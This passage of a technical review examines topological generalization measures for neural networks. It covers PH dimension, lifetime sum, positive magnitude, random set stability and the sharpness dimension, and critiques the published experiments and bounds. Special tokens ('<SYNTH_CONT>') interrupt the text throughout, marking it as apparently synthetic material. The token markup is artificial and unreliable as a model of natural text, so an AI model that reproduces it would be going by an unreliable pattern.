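The last row also differs from the values in the paper's appendix for the same experiment. It would be one of the few good Euclidean results on a transformer, so it is best not to rely on it. The errors do not affect the comparison between the lifetime sum and the PH dimension under $\rho_S$.

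Under $\rho_S$, $s=\sqrt n$ is better than $s=0.01$ by a wide margin for the graph networks, but it is not better in every transformer result, although the paper describes it as consistently better. For positive magnitude, $s=0.01$ has the higher average on Swin under both $\rho_S$ (0.64 against 0.58) and the Euclidean distance (0.58 against 0.07), and on ViT under the Euclidean distance (0.63 against 0.18).

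Changing the optimizer had little effect on the new measures but more on the PH dimension, which had high coefficients under $\rho_S$ when the trajectories came from SGD. Dupuis and colleagues also used SGD in 2023, so their good results for the PH dimension and its poor results here may both be correct.

In one appendix experiment, Andreeva and colleagues compared their measures with a simpler quantity, the variance of the gradient, which describes how much the proposed step changes from one random batch to another. Gradient variance correlated with the gap about as well as their measures did, and it can be computed without a spanning tree or a table of 12.5 million pairwise distances. One comparison cannot settle which is better in general, but it leaves open whether the topology adds anything to a measure of how noisy the optimizer is.

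### Objections to the PH dimension

The most detailed criticism of this approach appeared at the same conference. In *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024) repeated Dupuis and colleagues' 2023 experiments and added statistical tests. They trained fully connected networks of 5 and 7 layers on California house prices and MNIST, and AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10. They trained each network with SGD until it converged, then for 5,000 more iterations. For house prices and MNIST, they repeated the whole grid of experiments with ten random seeds.

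They first asked how well the settings alone predict the error. On MNIST with 7 layers, the PH dimension under $\rho_S$ had an average granulated coefficient of 0.90, while the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training, had a coefficient of −0.91. On AlexNet, the ratio had a coefficient of −0.94, while the PH dimension had 0.85 with the Euclidean distance and −0.07 with $\rho_S$. On house prices, the ratio had coefficients of only 0.11 and 0.04, well below those of the PH dimension.

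The granulated coefficient does not solve this problem, because it fixes the batch size but varies the learning rate, which can affect both the measure and the error. Tan and colleagues therefore computed partial correlations. At each batch size, they removed the parts of the dimension and the error that the learning rate predicts, then correlated what was left. For the 5-layer network on MNIST with the Euclidean distance, the correlation remained significant at only one of six batch sizes. For the 7-layer network with $\rho_S$, it remained significant at all six, but fell from 0.82 at the smallest batch size to 0.30 at the largest. On house prices, the remaining correlation was often negative, reaching −0.82 in one case, meaning that a higher dimension went with a smaller error.

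Tan and colleagues also tested for conditional independence, meaning whether the error and the dimension are unrelated once the batch size and learning rate are fixed. They compared the observed dependence with the dependence after shuffling results among runs with the same settings. On MNIST, 20 of 24 tests found no significant dependence, whereas most tests on house prices did. They took the MNIST result as evidence that the relationship there is not directly causal. But with only ten seeds for each pair of settings, a test can easily miss a weak dependence.

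Two further experiments varied something other than the learning rate and batch size. In the first, they trained networks on random labels until the networks had memorized them, then continued training on the correct labels. Networks with this "adversarial initialization" fit the training data but generalize poorly. For the 5-layer network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, adversarial initialization led to larger errors but lower PH dimensions than normal training. For AlexNet, it led to a higher dimension, as expected if PH dimension tracks generalization.

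The second experiment varied the width of a convolutional network on CIFAR-100. As width increased, test accuracy rose, fell, and rose again, a pattern called double descent. The generalization error changed monotonically over the same range, and neither version of the PH dimension followed it. The Euclidean version showed the same double-descent pattern as test accuracy.

### Which objections apply to the new measures?

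Andreeva and colleagues respond that these criticisms rest on the limited settings of earlier work, and that their experiments "decisively demonstrate" that topological measures are robust indicators of generalization. That claim is too strong. They address the concern about small networks by testing a wider range of models, but they report no partial correlations or conditional independence tests, and they don't vary the starting weights or the width in their grids. Their results for the PH dimension on transformers, with batch-size coefficients of −0.67 and −0.47, support Tan and colleagues.

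The confounding objection may apply more strongly to the lifetime sum than to the PH dimension. If all distances in a trajectory double, the lifetime sum at $\alpha=1$ also doubles, while the PH dimension stays the same because it is a growth rate. A learning rate that only stretches the trajectory would therefore change the lifetime sum directly.

The new measures could also fail under adversarial initialization, since a network may settle into a small region of weights that all generalize poorly. This would not contradict the theorems, because the total mutual information could account for the larger error. Tan and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the failures of the PH dimension. Comparing models of different widths adds another difficulty, because the constants in the bounds may differ between models.

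No published study appears to have run these tests on the lifetime sum or positive magnitude. In a June 2025 talk with the same title as the paper, García-Redondo (2025) listed the measures of Andreeva and colleagues under future work. Tuci and colleagues later also varied the training set size, but to study stability.

*Approximating Metric Magnitude of Point Sets* (2024) comes closer to an intervention by adding a penalty on magnitude to the training loss. The network trained without the penalty had the largest test loss and generalization error. However, the penalty applies to the magnitude of a single network's weights, so the result provides little evidence about trajectories. The paper also uses faster approximations to extend the ViT trajectories from 5,000 to 10,000 vectors.

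### Diffusion models

In 2025, *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* applied the measures to networks that generate images by removing noise step by step. The gap here was the difference between test and training loss on noise removal. The experiments used Adam, varied the learning rate and batch size, and recorded 5,000 iterations after the main training. The image collections were small, with 702 training images of butterflies and 1,020 of flowers.

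The paper reports very good correlations for all three measures on both collections, though they are slightly worse for positive magnitude at $s=0.01$. Results on MNIST were mixed. The lifetime sum was less reliable, apparently because some runs had not converged. Positive magnitude at $s=\sqrt n$ reached its ceiling of about 5,000 in most runs, where nearly every iterate counts as a separate point, so it could no longer be used to distinguish those runs. The paper therefore suggests that $s=0.01$ might be the best choice for more complex datasets.

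The appendix lists the losses and measures for 16 runs on flowers, one for each combination of four learning rates and four batch sizes. This is enough to compute Kendall's coefficients and to try the simplest of the checks by Tan and colleagues on the new measures:

| Quantity | All pairs | Learning rate | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime sum | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Positive magnitude, $s=\sqrt n$ | 0.83 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
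| Positive magnitude, $s=0.01$ | 0.53 | −0.58 | 1.00 |
| Squared gradient norm × batch size | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Batch size ÷ learning rate | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The measure in the last row can be computed without training, and it ranks the 16 runs better than any of the topological measures. The gradient norm also ranks them better when only the learning rate varies. Positive magnitude at $s=0.01$ ranks most learning rates in the wrong order. This is not obvious from the paper's scatter plots, and it is a reason not to recommend that scale. These results show that coefficients as high as 0.75 and 1.00 can arise where the settings alone predict the gap at least as well, though 16 runs on one small dataset are not enough to conclude that the lifetime sum carries no information beyond the settings.

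## Can the bound be computed without the mutual information term?

The bound can be computed only in part without the mutual information term. Nobody knows how to compute the total mutual information for a network trained with SGD or Adam, so neither 2024 theorem gives a numerical bound. Tuci and colleagues replaced that term with a stability parameter, which one can estimate by training a network twice on slightly different data. Their calculated bounds are roughly ten times the measured gaps and rest on an optimistic estimate of stability.

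### What the term measures

The optimizer chooses the trajectory using the same examples that later determine its training loss. A low training loss is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for weights fixed in advance. To measure the dependence, let $S'$ be a second training set, drawn independently of both $S$ and the trajectory $\mathcal W$. The total mutual information is

$$I_\infty(S,\mathcal W)=\log\,\sup_A\frac{\Pr[(S,\mathcal W)\in A]}{\Pr[(S',\mathcal W)\in A]},$$

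where $A$ ranges over all events. It is zero if the trajectory ignores the data.

If a classical bound fails with probability $p$ when the data and trajectory are independent, then by the definition of $I_\infty$ it fails with probability at most $e^{I_\infty}p$ for the real pair. Setting $p=\zeta e^{-I_\infty}$ keeps this probability at most $\zeta$ and replaces the usual $\log(1/\zeta)$ with $I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)$. This gives the data-dependence term $3B\sqrt{(I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta))/(2n)}$.

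The mutual information term can make the bound vacuous. Suppose the $n$ examples are fair coin flips and the optimizer follows a different trajectory for every dataset, so the trajectory determines the dataset. A given dataset has probability $2^{-n}$, and so does the pair of that dataset and its trajectory. If the two were independent, the pair would have probability $2^{-2n}$. The ratio is $2^n$, so $I_\infty=n\log2$. The mutual information term is then at least $3B\sqrt{(\log 2)/2}\approx1.77B$ for every $n$, although no generalization error can exceed $B$. With continuous data, $I_\infty$ can be infinite.

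With 50,000 examples, the mutual information term stays below $0.1B$ only if $I_\infty$ is at most about 111 nats, or 160 bits, for the entire training set, so even a modest guarantee requires weak dependence on the training data.

Andreeva and colleagues say the main limitation of their theory is their lack of understanding of the mutual information term, and that the number of weights could make it intractable to compute directly. According to Leroux and colleagues, such terms can be controlled analytically for continuous Langevin dynamics, an idealized optimizer with constant added noise, but no usable bound exists for SGD or Adam. They describe stability as the only known approach for such optimizers.

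### Random set stability

An algorithm is stable if replacing a few training examples changes its result only slightly. Classical stability concerns a single output. Foster and colleagues extended it to sets in 2019, but their version does not account for the optimizer's randomness, and evaluating their bound would take a number of training runs exponential in $n$. Tuci, Bastian, Dupuis, Navab, Birdal and Şimşekli addressed both problems in a July 2025 paper, revised in January 2026.

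Their definition compares two runs with the same random choices $U$, such as the order of the batches, on datasets that differ in $J$ examples. Pick any vector $w$ on the first trajectory, for instance the one that generalizes worst. Random set stability requires a partner $w'$ on the second trajectory such that

$$\mathbb E_U\,|\ell(w,z)-\ell(w',z)|\le\beta_nJ\quad\text{for every example }z.$$

The partner may come from a different iteration, but it must not depend on $z$. A smaller $\beta_n$ means a more stable algorithm.

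To use this, Tuci and colleagues split the $n$ examples into blocks of size $J$. For each block, they imagine replacing its examples with fresh ones and training again. The new trajectory never saw the original block, so for that trajectory these $J$ examples are as good as new data, and the standard Rademacher argument applies. Moving from the old trajectory to the new one changes a loss by at most $J\beta_n$ on average. The argument does this twice, for the expected loss and for the training loss. Averaging over the blocks gives their Lemma 3.4:

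$$\mathbb E[\text{worst-case error}]\le 2\,\mathbb E[\mathrm{Rad}_J(\mathcal W)]+2J\beta_n,$$

where $\mathrm{Rad}_J(\mathcal W)$ is the Rademacher complexity of the trajectory on $J$ fresh examples. It shrinks like $1/\sqrt J$, while the second term grows with $J$. For a single output vector, $J=1$ recovers the classical stability bound up to a factor of 2. For a fixed set of weights, which has $\beta_n=0$, $J=n$ recovers the classical Rademacher bound.

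Choosing $J=\beta_n^{-2/3}$ makes both terms of order $\beta_n^{1/3}$. With the estimate behind the 2024 lifetime-sum bound, this yields Theorem 4.4:

$$\mathbb E[\text{worst-case error}]\le\beta_n^{1/3}\left(2+2B+2B\,\mathbb E\sqrt{2\log(1+K_{n,\alpha}E_\alpha)}\right).$$

A second inequality has the same factor $\beta_n^{1/3}$ and uses positive magnitude at a scale proportional to $\beta_n^{-1/3}$. The total mutual information no longer appears in either inequality.

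If $\beta_n$ is of order $1/n$, the new bound shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for the 2024 bounds. At $n=50{,}000$ these rates are 0.027 and 0.0045. Halving the new bound takes eight times as much data instead of four. But the faster rate requires $I_\infty$ to stay bounded as $n$ grows, and in the coin-flip example the data-dependence term does not shrink.

### What the replacement costs

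The new theorem bounds only the average gap over training sets and random choices, whereas the 2024 theorems hold with high probability for an individual run. The gap could average 5 percentage points even if it were 100 points in one run out of twenty.

It also works only with the Euclidean distance. The Rademacher complexity now uses fresh examples, but the distance $\rho_S$ compares losses on the training examples, and two networks with the same loss on every training example can have different losses on new ones. This restriction matters because most of the 2024 measures tracked the gap on transformers better with $\rho_S$ than with the Euclidean distance.

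In return, the loss needs to be Lipschitz only on the trajectory itself. A bounded loss on a finite trajectory always has a Lipschitz constant, such as $B$ divided by the smallest distance between two distinct vectors. With that constant, however, the lifetime-sum bound is worse than one based on counting the iterates.

Stability is the hardest requirement. Tuci and colleagues show that if the loss is $L$-Lipschitz and replacing one example moves the $k$-th weight vector by at most $\delta_k$ on average, then $\beta_n\le L\sum_k\delta_k$. For convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses, $\delta_k$ is of order $k/n$, so the sum over $T$ iterations is of order $T^2/n$. With 5,000 iterations and 50,000 examples, $T^2/n$ is 500, before multiplying by the step size and other constants.

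Their result for non-convex losses covers SGD with one example per step, weights confined to a ball, and step sizes that shrink at least as fast as $1/k$. The bound on $\beta_n$ then grows at least in proportion to $T/n$. If the number of iterations rises in proportion to the dataset, as it does for a fixed number of passes through the data, this guarantee does not improve with more data. The experiments use Adam, which neither result covers. The claim in the paper's conclusion that random set stability holds for practically used algorithms is therefore too strong.

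### Bounds of 48 to 105 percentage points

Without a theoretical value, one can try to measure $\beta_n$. Tuci and colleagues measured it for a vision transformer with about 1.2 million weights on CIFAR-100 and a GraphSAGE network with about 0.2 million on the MNIST graphs. They trained each network, then continued training for 500 iterations on data it had not seen. They repeated the second stage with 50 examples replaced, matched each vector on one trajectory with the closest in loss on the other, and recorded the largest remaining difference. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

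The bound they calculated uses the number of iterates, $T=500$, in place of the lifetime sum or positive magnitude:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{J}}+2J\beta_n$$

for the 0-1 loss. The table gives the gap and the bounds in percentage points. The last column is a recalculation.

| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | $10^4\beta_n$ | Measured gap | Published bound | Bound at best $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
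| ViT | $10^{-4}$ | 64 | 4.72 | 10.2 | 104 | 68 |
| ViT | $10^{-4}$ | 128 | 5.52 | 12.8 | 105 | 72 |
| ViT | $10^{-5}$ | 64 | 2.16 | 7.2 | 68 | 53 |
| ViT | $10^{-5}$ | 128 | 2.24 | 6.4 | 69 | 53 |
| GraphSAGE | $10^{-4}$ | 64 | 2.56 | 5.5 | 76 | 56 |
| GraphSAGE | $10^{-4}$ | 128 | 2.64 | 5.2 | 76 | 56 |
| GraphSAGE | $10^{-5}$ | 64 | 0.64 | 4.6 | 48 | 35 |
| GraphSAGE | $10^{-5}$ | 128 | 0.80 | 4.8 | 49 | 38 |

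The published bounds are 8 to 15 times the measured gaps, and two of them exceed 100 points, which makes them useless. Part of the excess comes from a slip in the appendix. The formula there for the best block size contains $(\log T)^{-1/3}$, but minimizing the expression gives $(\log T)^{1/3}$. The published figure in the first row matches $J=50$:

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2\log 500}{50}}+2\cdot50\cdot0.000472\approx0.997+0.047=1.044.$$

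With $J=250$, the same expression is about 0.68. The last column uses the corrected formula and ignores the requirement that $J$ divide $n$. All eight bounds in that column are below 100 points.

The learning rates are uncertain because the paper's text lists $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$ for this experiment, but its table lists $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-5}$. In the table, a higher learning rate always goes with a larger $\beta_n$ and a larger gap. For batch size, $\beta_n$ and the gap move in the same direction in only two of the four pairs.

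The stability estimate is a bigger problem. The definition requires an upper bound that holds for every possible example, and Tuci and colleagues acknowledge that a finite sample makes their estimate optimistic. Their text describes a maximum over the evaluation examples, but the algorithm in the appendix takes an average, and the published numbers fit an average over 500 examples. In the last row, for instance, $50\beta_n=0.004$, which means two of the 500 examples changed between right and wrong.

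The algorithm also excludes the examples it has just exchanged, although the two runs should differ most on these. Suppose a run fits its training data perfectly and gets 10% of new examples wrong, the same ones at every iteration. If we replace one training example and train again, the first run classifies the removed example correctly, but there is a 10% chance that the second run, which never saw it, gets it wrong at every iteration. In that case, no choice of partner removes the difference. So $\beta_n$ is at least 0.1, and the formula behind the table gives a bound of about 400 points.

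$\beta_n$ can be smaller when a run's predictions on new data change between iterations, because an iterate's partner may come from a different iteration. When the predictions are steady and training accuracy is perfect, $\beta_n$ can shrink like $1/n$ only if the generalization gap does too, so the $n^{-1/3}$ rate is doubtful for such networks.

### The lifetime sum and the amount of data

The 2024 experiments kept the training set fixed. In a further experiment, Tuci and colleagues varied its size, the learning rate and the batch size over a grid of 80 combinations per model. They ran 5,000 iterations and computed the lifetime sum from 1,500 of them, using the Euclidean distance. They also improved how they measured the gap by comparing test and training loss at the same iteration, so a brief collapse of both no longer counts as a failure to generalize.

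The lifetime sum rose more steeply with the gap when $n$ was larger. Tuci and colleagues take this as strong support for Theorem 4.4. If $\beta_n$ shrinks as $n$ grows, the same gap requires a larger lifetime sum for the inequality to hold. But the inequality only sets a minimum for the lifetime sum and does not predict a slope. The slope would also increase if more data compressed the gaps while the spread of the lifetime sums stayed the same.

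At a fixed learning rate, the lifetime sum and positive magnitude both increased with $n$ and then levelled off. More data normally reduces the gap, so neither quantity can be used alone to compare runs with different amounts of data. The correlation between lifetime sum and gap also weakened at larger $n$, especially for GraphSAGE. Tuci and colleagues suspect that these runs had more difficulty reaching a local minimum.

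### The sharpness dimension

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz, Şimşekli and Birdal (2026) proposed a measure that does not require a recorded trajectory. With large learning rates, networks often train near the edge of stability, where the weights keep moving instead of settling at a point. In a valley with curvature $a$, a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $|1-\eta a|$. The edge is at $a=2/\eta$, above which this factor exceeds 1.

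The sharpness dimension compares the directions in which a step stretches small differences between weight vectors with those in which it shrinks them. For gradient descent, the stretching factors $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $I-\eta H$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Let $\lambda_k$ be the largest value of $\log\sigma_k$ over the set where the optimizer ends up, averaged over the random batches. If $j$ is the largest number for which $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j\ge0$, and $j$ is at least 1 and below the number of weights, the sharpness dimension is

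$$j+\frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_j}{|\lambda_{j+1}|}.$$

For $\lambda=(0.2,-0.1,-0.4)$, the sums are 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3, so $j=2$ and the dimension is $2+0.1/0.4=2.25$.

This approach brings back the long-run limit that the 2024 paper had removed. The theorem bounds the worst-case error on a pullback attractor, which is the set that the present weights approach as the optimizer starts further and further in the past, with an infinite sequence of batches held fixed. A finite run need not lie on this set. The bound also holds only for covering radii below an unknown threshold that depends on $n$.

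The attractor may also be too large to give an informative bound, because it has to attract every bounded set of starting weights. If a weight vector has zero gradient on every training example, no step moves it, so it must belong to the attractor, even if it memorizes the data and generalizes badly. The worst-case error over the attractor then includes that vector's error, even if the actual run never reaches it.

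The main theorem also contains the total mutual information, in the term $I_\infty/\sqrt n$, with no square root over $I_\infty$. In the coin-flip example with $n = 50{,}000$, this term would be about 155. The paper offers another version of the theorem that uses random set stability instead of mutual information.

The experiments are more encouraging. On a three-layer MNIST network with 12,960 weights, the sharpness dimension had the strongest correlation with the gap, while the lifetime sum had only a weak positive one. On a five-layer network, the PH dimension did slightly better when one setting varied at a time, but an estimate of the sharpness dimension did best over the whole grid. For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, smoothed estimates of the sharpness dimension had the most consistent positive correlations across three optimizers. But Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues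 calculated these values from the curvature at a network's current weights, whereas the theorem uses the largest values over the whole attractor.
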